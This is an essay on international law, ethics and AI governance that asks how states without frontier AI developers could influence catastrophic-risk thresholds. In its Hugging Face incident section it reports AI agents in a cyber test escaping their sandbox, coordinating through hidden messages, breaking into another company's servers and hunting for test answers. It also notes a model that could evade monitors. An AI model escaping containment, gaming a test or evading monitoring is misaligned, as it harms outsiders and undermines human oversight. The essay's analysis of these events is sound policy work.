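# How states without frontier AI developers can claim a say over catastrophic-risk thresholds

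## Who sets catastrophic AI thresholds now

A few companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models are acquiring abilities that could kill people on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A threshold is the point at which such an ability requires the developer to add protections, hold the model back or stop work on it. For now, the companies mostly set these thresholds themselves, with light supervision from the governments that host them, although a wrong decision could harm any country. Other governments have started to claim a say.

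A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its home state is the state that hosts it and can regulate it directly. All other states are non-developing states. These include both poor countries and rich ones such as Switzerland, so the term does not mean "developing country".

### Thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sets one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) at the point where a model can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The company promises not to release a model that reaches this threshold until it has safeguards in place.

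A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an AI accident killing a thousand people. Risk thresholds are harder to apply than thresholds based only on what a model can do, because one must also estimate how many people would try to misuse it and how often the safeguards would fail. OpenAI has defined only part of a risk threshold. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It does not say how low a probability would be sufficient, so an outsider cannot check whether the company has stayed within its own tolerance.

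A red line prohibits a use, behaviour or capability outright. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, a definition taken from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign. One example would be a ban on AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without human permission. A developer that crosses a capability threshold can continue if it builds safeguards, but no safeguard makes crossing a red line acceptable.

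### From test to release

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. To qualify, a danger must plausibly lead to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the AI ability behind it. The harm must also be impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three dangers currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

| Danger | High threshold | Critical threshold |
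|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cyberattack | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
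| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully; one sign is a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. If doubt remains, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, weighing both the results and how much it trusts the tests.

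A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level. The group then judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation, which management accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this whole process in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattack, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that fell short of new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, placed the model at Critical and declared the company's new safeguards sufficient. Astra had found unknown flaws in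 a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with a summary of the evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026).

So less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. The framework did have some effect in that time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and in tests that used tricks to get round the model's refusals, Astra turned down 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor. (A two-week pause in some frontier training that summer had a separate cause: during a cyber test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

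But the procedure gave nobody outside the company a vote. OpenAI defined Critical and decided that Astra met the definition, then set the standard for adequate safeguards and decided that Astra met that too. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but only its own management could give or refuse approval. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to, and that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Nobody had to ask governments such as Kenya's or Switzerland's whether they accepted the remaining risk.

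OpenAI can also change the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting them, although it still applied its April 2025 definition to Astra two weeks later. The 2025 text also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

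Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, has gone further in tying its promises to what competitors do. Under its first policy, from 2023, the company would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures.

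Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a fair point about any single company, and also a reason for someone other than a company to set the limit. Anthropic seems to agree. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose.

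A company can also have trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold it set. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' worth of advance in one. If effective training scale normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

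In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. These statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced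 AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Deliberate slowing of this kind is called pacing.

### The lines that governments have drawn

Governments have mostly set a simpler threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which outsiders can estimate. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. These thresholds determine which developers owe extra duties, but not how dangerous a model may become. GovAI points out that lawmakers also used the frameworks of the companies they regulate as a foundation for the California and EU laws and for New York's RAISE Act.

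The US federal government has left catastrophic-risk thresholds to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. None of the layers specifies a capability at which a company must stop. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

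In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His plan for international agreement centres on democratic governments and on talks between the United States and China. States that neither host a frontier developer nor are close allies of a state that does would still have to wait for others to decide.

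### The promise at Seoul

Governments have once committed to work on shared thresholds, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. On the opening day, 16 AI companies signed voluntary commitments to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The next day, 22 May, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the EU made the governments' commitment in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States joined, but China did not. The other 26 states included Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

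Michelle Donelan, then the British digital secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported her remarks under a headline about nations setting red lines, but the ministers agreed to much less. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which risks would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. They were most worried that models could give non-state groups real help in making chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves. They prohibited nothing and left each government to build rules for its own jurisdiction.

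Companies have set out their side of the bargain in frameworks like OpenAI's, but the governments' side is harder to find in law. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer as they stood on 30 July 2026, more than two years after Seoul. Sixteen of the twenty, counting the EU, had joined the Seoul statement. Only 22 percent of the provisions the researchers found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The jurisdictions' prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to target what a person does with a system as what the system can do. The researchers treat an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit as something still to come.

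### The United Nations bodies

Every UN member state has at least some stake in two newer UN institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and had a preliminary report from the Panel to consider. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the Panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and concentrated at company level.

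Neither institution can set a threshold that binds a developer or its home state. The Panel can describe a danger and say how strong the evidence is, which would help anyone arguing over where to set a limit, but it does not decide how much danger to accept. The proposal that came out of Geneva, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", would connect existing initiatives without creating an international regulator. Chatham House states that this arrangement cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

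The Dialogue could still do useful groundwork. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that willing states agree by 2027 on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports. Shared terminology matters because governments that use the word "severe" in different ways cannot agree on a threshold for severe risk. A new secretary-general could neglect the Dialogue but could not abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it by resolution.

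Before these bodies existed, most states had little part in AI governance of any kind. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a smaller example. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. None was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee responsible for it in 2025, after the text was final.

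### Who the non-developing states are

Schwab and colleagues classify a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if, according to published estimates, no company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold. One sufficiently large training run could therefore move a country out of the group, and might also change its view on who should set catastrophic-risk thresholds.

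The members must all govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax, but they differ in almost every other way that matters to a negotiation. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Taiwan has a semiconductor industry that frontier developers depend on. Many members are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. Some belong to the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific that often negotiate together. Brazil and India belong to both groups.

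A country's wealth doesn't reliably predict how ambitious its AI rules will be. Kenya has the lowest score in the researchers' sample on a composite of economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and similar measures (3.42, against 8.15 for France), yet Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that the researchers found. Many governments, though, are more concerned with securing a fair share of AI's benefits through access to computing power, training for their workers and models that handle local languages. Such governments may hesitate to risk their limited goodwill with Washington or Beijing by arguing about thresholds.

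## Showing that the risk crosses borders

A government that wants a say over another country's AI developers must first explain why the risks they create concern it. The usual explanation is that these risks are externalities, the economic term for costs that an activity puts on people who have no say in it, as when factory smoke drifts over a neighbour's fields. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to frontier models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Criminals anywhere could use a model that can help design dangerous chemicals or find flaws in software, and an accident with it could have effects worldwide. Some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the argument comes partly from within the industry.

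Even a home state that acts in good faith and weighs its own gains and losses carefully will tend to accept more risk than the world as a whole should, because the harm to other states is an externality.

### The highest probability a state accepts

Suppose a state gains a benefit *b* if a developer goes ahead with a new model, and suffers a harm *h* if the model causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe has probability *p*, so the expected harm is *p* × *h*. The state expects a net benefit as long as *b* is larger than *p* × *h*, which means *p* must be smaller than *b*/*h*. This ratio is the state's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept.

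The following numbers are illustrative. The model brings the world a total benefit of 100, and a catastrophe would cause total harm of 10,000. The home state receives 60 of the benefit, through profits, taxes and military strength, and would bear 500 of the harm. A poorer state with a large population receives 0.1 of the benefit and would bear 100 of the harm.

| | Benefit | Harm | Highest probability accepted | Expected result at a 5% risk |
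|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | 60 | 500 | 12% | gains 35 |
| World as a whole | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | loses 400 |
| Poorer state | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | loses 4.9 |

At a risk of 5 percent, then, going ahead is worthwhile for the home state but not for the world as a whole. The home state's sums are correct, but they leave out the 9,500 of harm that would fall abroad.

A state's threshold is the world's threshold multiplied by the state's share of the benefit and divided by its share of the harm. The home state has 60 percent of the benefit and 5 percent of the harm, so it accepts twelve times the risk that the world should. The gap depends on these shares rather than on totals, which helps a claimant because nobody can credibly estimate the total harm of an AI catastrophe. The shares are easier to guess. If a worldwide catastrophe struck people roughly in proportion to population, the United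 States would bear about 4 percent of the harm.

But the calculation supports a limit of 1 percent rather than the poorer state's 0.1 percent. At a risk of 0.5 percent, the world's expected gain is 50 and the poorer state's expected loss is 0.4, which the home state could compensate for from its profits. The externality argument counts everyone's harms and benefits, so a government that wants a right to refuse a risk that is good for the world on balance needs a moral argument based on consent.

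Home states will reply that benefits cross borders too, as 40 of the 100 does in the example. If benefits spread much more widely, the conclusion would reverse. A home state that kept only 3 of the 100 would accept a risk of just 0.6 percent, and would be more cautious than the world should want. The claim therefore holds only if benefits are more concentrated than harms, which seems likely for frontier AI, at least for now. Ho and colleagues expected that many societies would lack the internet access, computing power and training to take full advantage of advanced AI, and that commercial gains could go mainly to developed countries.

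If better access to frontier models raised the poorer state's benefit from 0.1 to 1, its threshold would rise to 1 percent, the same as the world's. A government that bargains for access while pressing for strict thresholds should expect the other side to notice that access would raise its own threshold.

A second reply, that nobody knows *p*, is true, but the thresholds in the table do not depend on *p*. If the real risk is below 0.1 percent, all three parties should accept it, and if it is above 12 percent, all three should refuse. Uncertainty matters between those figures. Suppose experts can only narrow the risk to between 2 and 10 percent. That whole range is acceptable to the home state but not to the world, so they would still disagree even if both accepted the same experts' estimate.

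The calculation treats a loss of 100 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, although the larger loss might destroy a country. It also covers only one decision, while developers release one model after another. If ten releases each carry an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 percent.

Rivalry between developers' home states is the most awkward omission for a claimant. If an American company held back and a Chinese one would impose the same risk a few months later, that restraint would remove little of the danger and lose much of the benefit. Ho and colleagues thought the geopolitical benefits of AI might discourage states from regulating it adequately. A home state can fairly use this point against a limit that binds it alone, but the point is much less persuasive against a limit that also binds its rival.

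### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an internal test at OpenAI harmed outsiders. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. AI agents working on the test found ways out of an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. They left messages for one another in a shared system, pooled their discoveries and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test.

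From 10 July the agents worked their way into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. They had also gained a foothold in an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, but neither intrusion improved their scores.

OpenAI had missed chances to stop it. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

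Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI traced it to one of its own models on 20 July, through its own investigation, and announced this the next day.

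The incident is incomplete evidence of harm across borders. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the main victim was in the same country as the developer. The damage was also tiny compared with the thousands of deaths that OpenAI counts as severe harm. The incident is therefore more useful as evidence about *p* than about *h*, because it shows that a leading developer can lose control of a test that it designed to be isolated. It also shows how a decision can harm an outsider that had no part in it. The agents travelled over the internet, and the method did not depend on the victim being American.

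Some experts warned against interpreting the agent's behavior as rebellion. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what it was asked. The distinction affects how to fix the problem but doesn't change the externality, since Hugging Face had to clean up its servers either way.

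Governments treated the incident as an international matter. In September the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from a campaign group that wants much stricter regulation.

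### The no-harm rule

The no-harm rule is international law's version of the externality argument. It requires a state to use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. In the classic case, a smelter at Trail, in Canada, was sending fumes into the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that Canada had a duty to bring the smelter's conduct into line with international law. The duty fell on the state even though a private company ran the smelter, just as private companies now run frontier AI.

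The United States won that case, and it had argued for a demanding standard of care long before. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy, Britain said that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted diligence in proportion to the danger and the strength of the state responsible. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking a state's duty to amend its laws when they are too weak. A government that brings a claim to Washington could cite the United States' own argument.

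*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. It defines risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and its magnitude, which is close to *p* × *h*. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted the same pairing of probabilities and harms in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

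The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who guided the drafting as the Commission's special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them. A state can dispute any particular article, such as the one on how long to wait for a neighbour's reply, more easily than the basic duty, which courts have since confirmed as customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

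In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on their shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it does not assess the effects of a project that may cause serious harm across a border.

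In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm applies to the climate. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from the Trail smelter, and not a worldwide process with many contributors. The Court held that the standard of care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. It also found that a risk of significant harm can exist where many states and companies contribute to it and nobody can work out each one's share.

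The opinion also makes it easier for distant states to complain. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court treated protecting the climate as a duty that each state owes to the international community as a whole. If states owed the same kind of duty to prevent catastrophic AI risk, Kenya would not have to prove that a model in California endangered Kenyans more than anyone else. But advisory opinions are not binding by themselves, and this one is about the environment.

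Proving causation is hard, as a home state will certainly point out. Even in the Trail case, which involved a single smelter, the tribunal relied on what it called probably the most thorough study ever made of an area exposed to industrial smoke. Hugging Face had thousands of records of the attack and still needed OpenAI to identify the model. A state in the same position would depend on evidence held by a foreign company, and if the model's weights were public, perhaps no company would have that evidence.

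This is a serious obstacle to compensation, the subject of *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), but a smaller one to a claim over thresholds, because the duty to prevent harm applies before any harm has occurred. The claimant has to show a foreseeable risk rather than trace a past injury. The International Law Commission's test was what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the people running the activity underestimated the danger. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" for the world and wrote that many other models would soon have comparable abilities. The United States would now find it hard to argue that such a risk was unforeseeable.

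### Does the rule cover AI?

No court has applied the no-harm rule to a frontier model, and there are real doubts about whether it fits. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a limit the Commission added to exclude harm from economic and monetary policy. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone decides to use the weapons in a war.

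By that logic, the rule covers an AI system that escapes its developer's control more easily than one that a terrorist misuses, because misuse involves a separate human decision. Even an escaped system might not qualify if it only copies or deletes data. A model that shut down a power grid or helped to release a pathogen would have physical effects, but the home state could still argue that these did not result from the physical nature of the activity, as an explosion results from the nature of explosives. The rule applies more clearly to ordinary environmental damage from AI. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, for example, examines the cross-border carbon emissions and water stress of 247 data-centre projects.

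A claimant could rely instead on the more general duty behind these cases, which is that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. States accept this duty in principle but disagree over whether it binds them online. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes due diligence as part of a voluntary framework for state conduct in cyberspace, though some states consider it binding. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, so interested governments have a chance to argue for a broad reading. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents, and that qualifier seems about right.

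Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further on different grounds, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive this obligation from the right to life, read together with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. This argument would avoid the trouble over physical consequences. It also deals directly with disputed probabilities. The three lawyers concede that experts agree on no exact figure, only that the risk is above zero.

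Four months later, the International Court of Justice gave this reasoning some support, but less than states without frontier developers would need. It agreed that a state fails in due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". But it treated precaution as a guide to how much care the existing duty requires, not as a separate obligation covering every technology. The Court also called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the science of the risk was beyond dispute. Scientists agree far less about the risks of AI, so a court might well require less of the states where it is developed. The UN's scientific panel could narrow that gap in agreement over time.

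The argument from the right to life has another limit. It would require the United States to regulate its developers, but would not by itself require it to ask Kenya or Switzerland how strict to be. The rules on notification and consultation are more useful for that.

### What a home state would have to do

If the 2001 articles had applied to OpenAI's Astra model, OpenAI would have needed the US government's permission, and the government would have had to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment found a significant risk, the government would have had to notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their replies before authorising Astra. In reality, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning.

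A state with reasonable grounds for concern would not have to wait for a notice. It could send the United States a documented explanation and ask for an assessment. If the United States refused, it would have to give its reasons in writing and, on request, consult with that state. During the consultations, it would have to introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Notifying almost every country separately would be clumsy, but the International Law Commission expected that states might share information through an international organisation when many of them were affected.

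Still, none of this gives affected states a veto. The Commission refused to include one, and if consultations fail, the home state may go ahead as long as it takes the others' interests into account. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but not its duty to prevent pollution, and the mill stayed open.

During consultations, the two sides must seek a fair balance of interests. One factor is the importance of the activity to the home state compared with the potential harm to the others. In the illustrative example, at a risk of 5 percent, the benefit at home would be 60 and the expected harm abroad would be 475. Real negotiators will not have such exact numbers, and the articles give no factor a fixed weight.

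The claimants' own laws may also weaken their case. The International Law Commission thought it might generally be unreasonable for affected states to demand much stricter prevention from the home state than they apply to the same activity themselves. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires model evaluations. A home state could fairly ask why it should accept a rule that its critics have not passed. The claimants could answer that a rich state with an advanced legal system may owe a higher standard, which the Commission also accepted. But they would do better to pass the rule themselves first.

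Secrecy could also weaken the procedure. A home state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, and the details of a model's ability to attack computer systems could be both. It must still cooperate in good faith and share what it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. Another government might learn enough from this to prepare its hospitals or banks, but probably not enough to check whether the developer had measured the model's abilities properly.

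The last difficulty is that due diligence only requires a state to make an effort, so a catastrophe could follow even if the home state had not broken the law. But the International Court of Justice still requires a state to regulate both public and private operators, enforce the rules and actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. It expects more of states with greater means. For an AI developer's home state, this would turn attention from OpenAI's conduct in July to the government's, including whether any law required the company to monitor its most dangerous tests and whether any official checked.

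The White House Accord, which is not legally binding, would be a weak answer. The Court also considers current international standards, including non-binding ones, when deciding how much care is due. Claimants could therefore cite the Seoul statement, which the United States joined. But neither the statement nor the no-harm rule contains a figure. A state can use the rule to demand an assessment, a warning and a hearing, but not to settle whether the limit should be 12 percent or 1 percent.

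## Arguing from consent and equal standing

The externality argument can count against the people at risk. In the example above, the home state could pay the poorer state 0.4, its expected loss from a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, and go ahead. A government that still objects must argue that its people should have been asked first, or at least given a part in the decision. Philosophers have worked on this kind of argument since the 1970s, mostly in relation to traffic, factories and nuclear power.

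### Wronging people without harming them

Suppose an engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. The bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing, but it holds. Most people would say the engineer acted wrongly, although nobody was harmed. Hansson (2004) uses this case in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* to show that a good outcome does not make a decision right. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model cannot cite the absence of a catastrophe as proof that it had the right to take the risk.

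A positive expected benefit is also not enough to justify imposing a risk. Hansson imagines a polluting factory whose economic value to Sweden outweighs the total risk to health. The neighbours carry all of that risk and receive little of the money. The factory would pass a standard risk analysis, which adds up benefits and harms without regard to who gets which. Hansson objects that this method lets a large enough advantage to one person justify any disadvantage to another.

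In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian Nozick (1974) considered a harder case, in which the victim receives enough money to come out ahead. He asked why people shouldn't be allowed to break each other's arms if they pay full compensation. Part of his answer distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave the victim glad that the thing happened, from market compensation, which is what the victim could have obtained by bargaining beforehand. In the example, full compensation for the poorer state would be 0.4. After paying it, the home state would still expect to gain about 57, and the poorer state would never have had the chance to ask for a share of that gain.

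Nozick's answer also appeals to fear. Someone who learns that a stranger may take his car next month, and will pay for every inconvenience, does not spend the month afraid. He would fear an assault even if he knew he would be compensated. Many people who are never assaulted would also be afraid, and they would receive no compensation. Nozick concluded that society may prohibit such acts instead of allowing them on the condition that victims are compensated. An engineered pathogen seems much closer to the assault than to the borrowed car. But Nozick admitted that people who grew up surrounded by a danger might learn to tolerate it, in which case fear would be a rather shallow reason for a prohibition.

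Nozick also saw that acts can be alarming together even when each is too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause worry. Banning them all would be too strict, so somebody has to choose which to allow. Society might, for instance, accept the danger that trains pose to passers-by but forbid compulsory Russian roulette at the same odds, because trains are useful. Nozick was writing about people who live without a government, and he pointed out that none of them has the authority to make this choice.

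States are in much the same position over frontier AI, since nobody has the authority to decide which releases are worth the risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it. This point is useful to a claimant because it concerns where the limit should be, not just who should pay afterwards.

### The trouble with a veto

The strongest version of the consent argument would forbid anyone to impose a risk on others without their agreement. Hansson shows that this would lead to an absurd "society of stalemates", in which you could stop him from driving in your town and he could stop you from heating your house with coal. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) discusses the same difficulty, which critics have used to argue that there can be no right against risk at all.

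Unanimity is no easier among states. If each of the United Nations' 193 members had an independent 99 percent chance of agreeing to a release, all of them would agree only about 14 percent of the time. Some of the refusals would come from dictators. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) rejects the rule that an institution is legitimate only if every state consents to it, because that rule would give tyrannies a veto.

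A veto can also block safety measures. Delaying a model also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug it helped to discover. If people may refuse any decision that puts them at risk, those patients could refuse a limit. Without agreement, the outcome depends on the default, which at present is that the developer goes ahead. A government that demands unanimity for releases would have to explain why limits should not need it as well.

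Some philosophers have replaced actual consent with the consent people would give under fair conditions. They imagine people choosing the rules of a society before knowing what position each will have in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two versions. John Harsanyi thought such people would choose whatever had the highest expected value, which in the example means accepting a risk of up to 1 percent. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Someone who applied that rule to catastrophes might refuse any risk at all, unless doing without the model could end just as badly. So hypothetical consent supports 1 percent or zero, depending on how cautious we assume people should be, and the governments disagree about that assumption.

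Holm examines two ways to keep a right against risk without bringing society to a halt. One is a cut-off, below which imposing a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick had considered a cut-off based on expected harm, so that the permitted probability would fall as the harm grew. If the cut-off were 0.5, a state that stood to lose 100 would have a right against any risk of 0.5 percent or more, and a state that stood to lose 1,000 would have a right against any risk of 0.05 percent or more. But the idea of a right gives no reason to choose 0.5. Nozick noted that, in the tradition he worked in, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so no amount is obviously too small to count.

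The other option, which Hansson takes, is to accept that other considerations can override the right. He starts from a right not to have others expose you to risk, then develops a rule for when they may do so anyway by revising a series of simpler rules.

| Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless... | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | Some people can gain by endangering others |
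| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would stop nearly all traffic and technology |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it, or it is part of a system in which several people run the same risk and that person gains overall | This covers only like-for-like exchanges, such as drivers who endanger one another |
| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | The system may leave some people barely better off than they would be outside society |
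| it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | Someone still has to define "equitable" |

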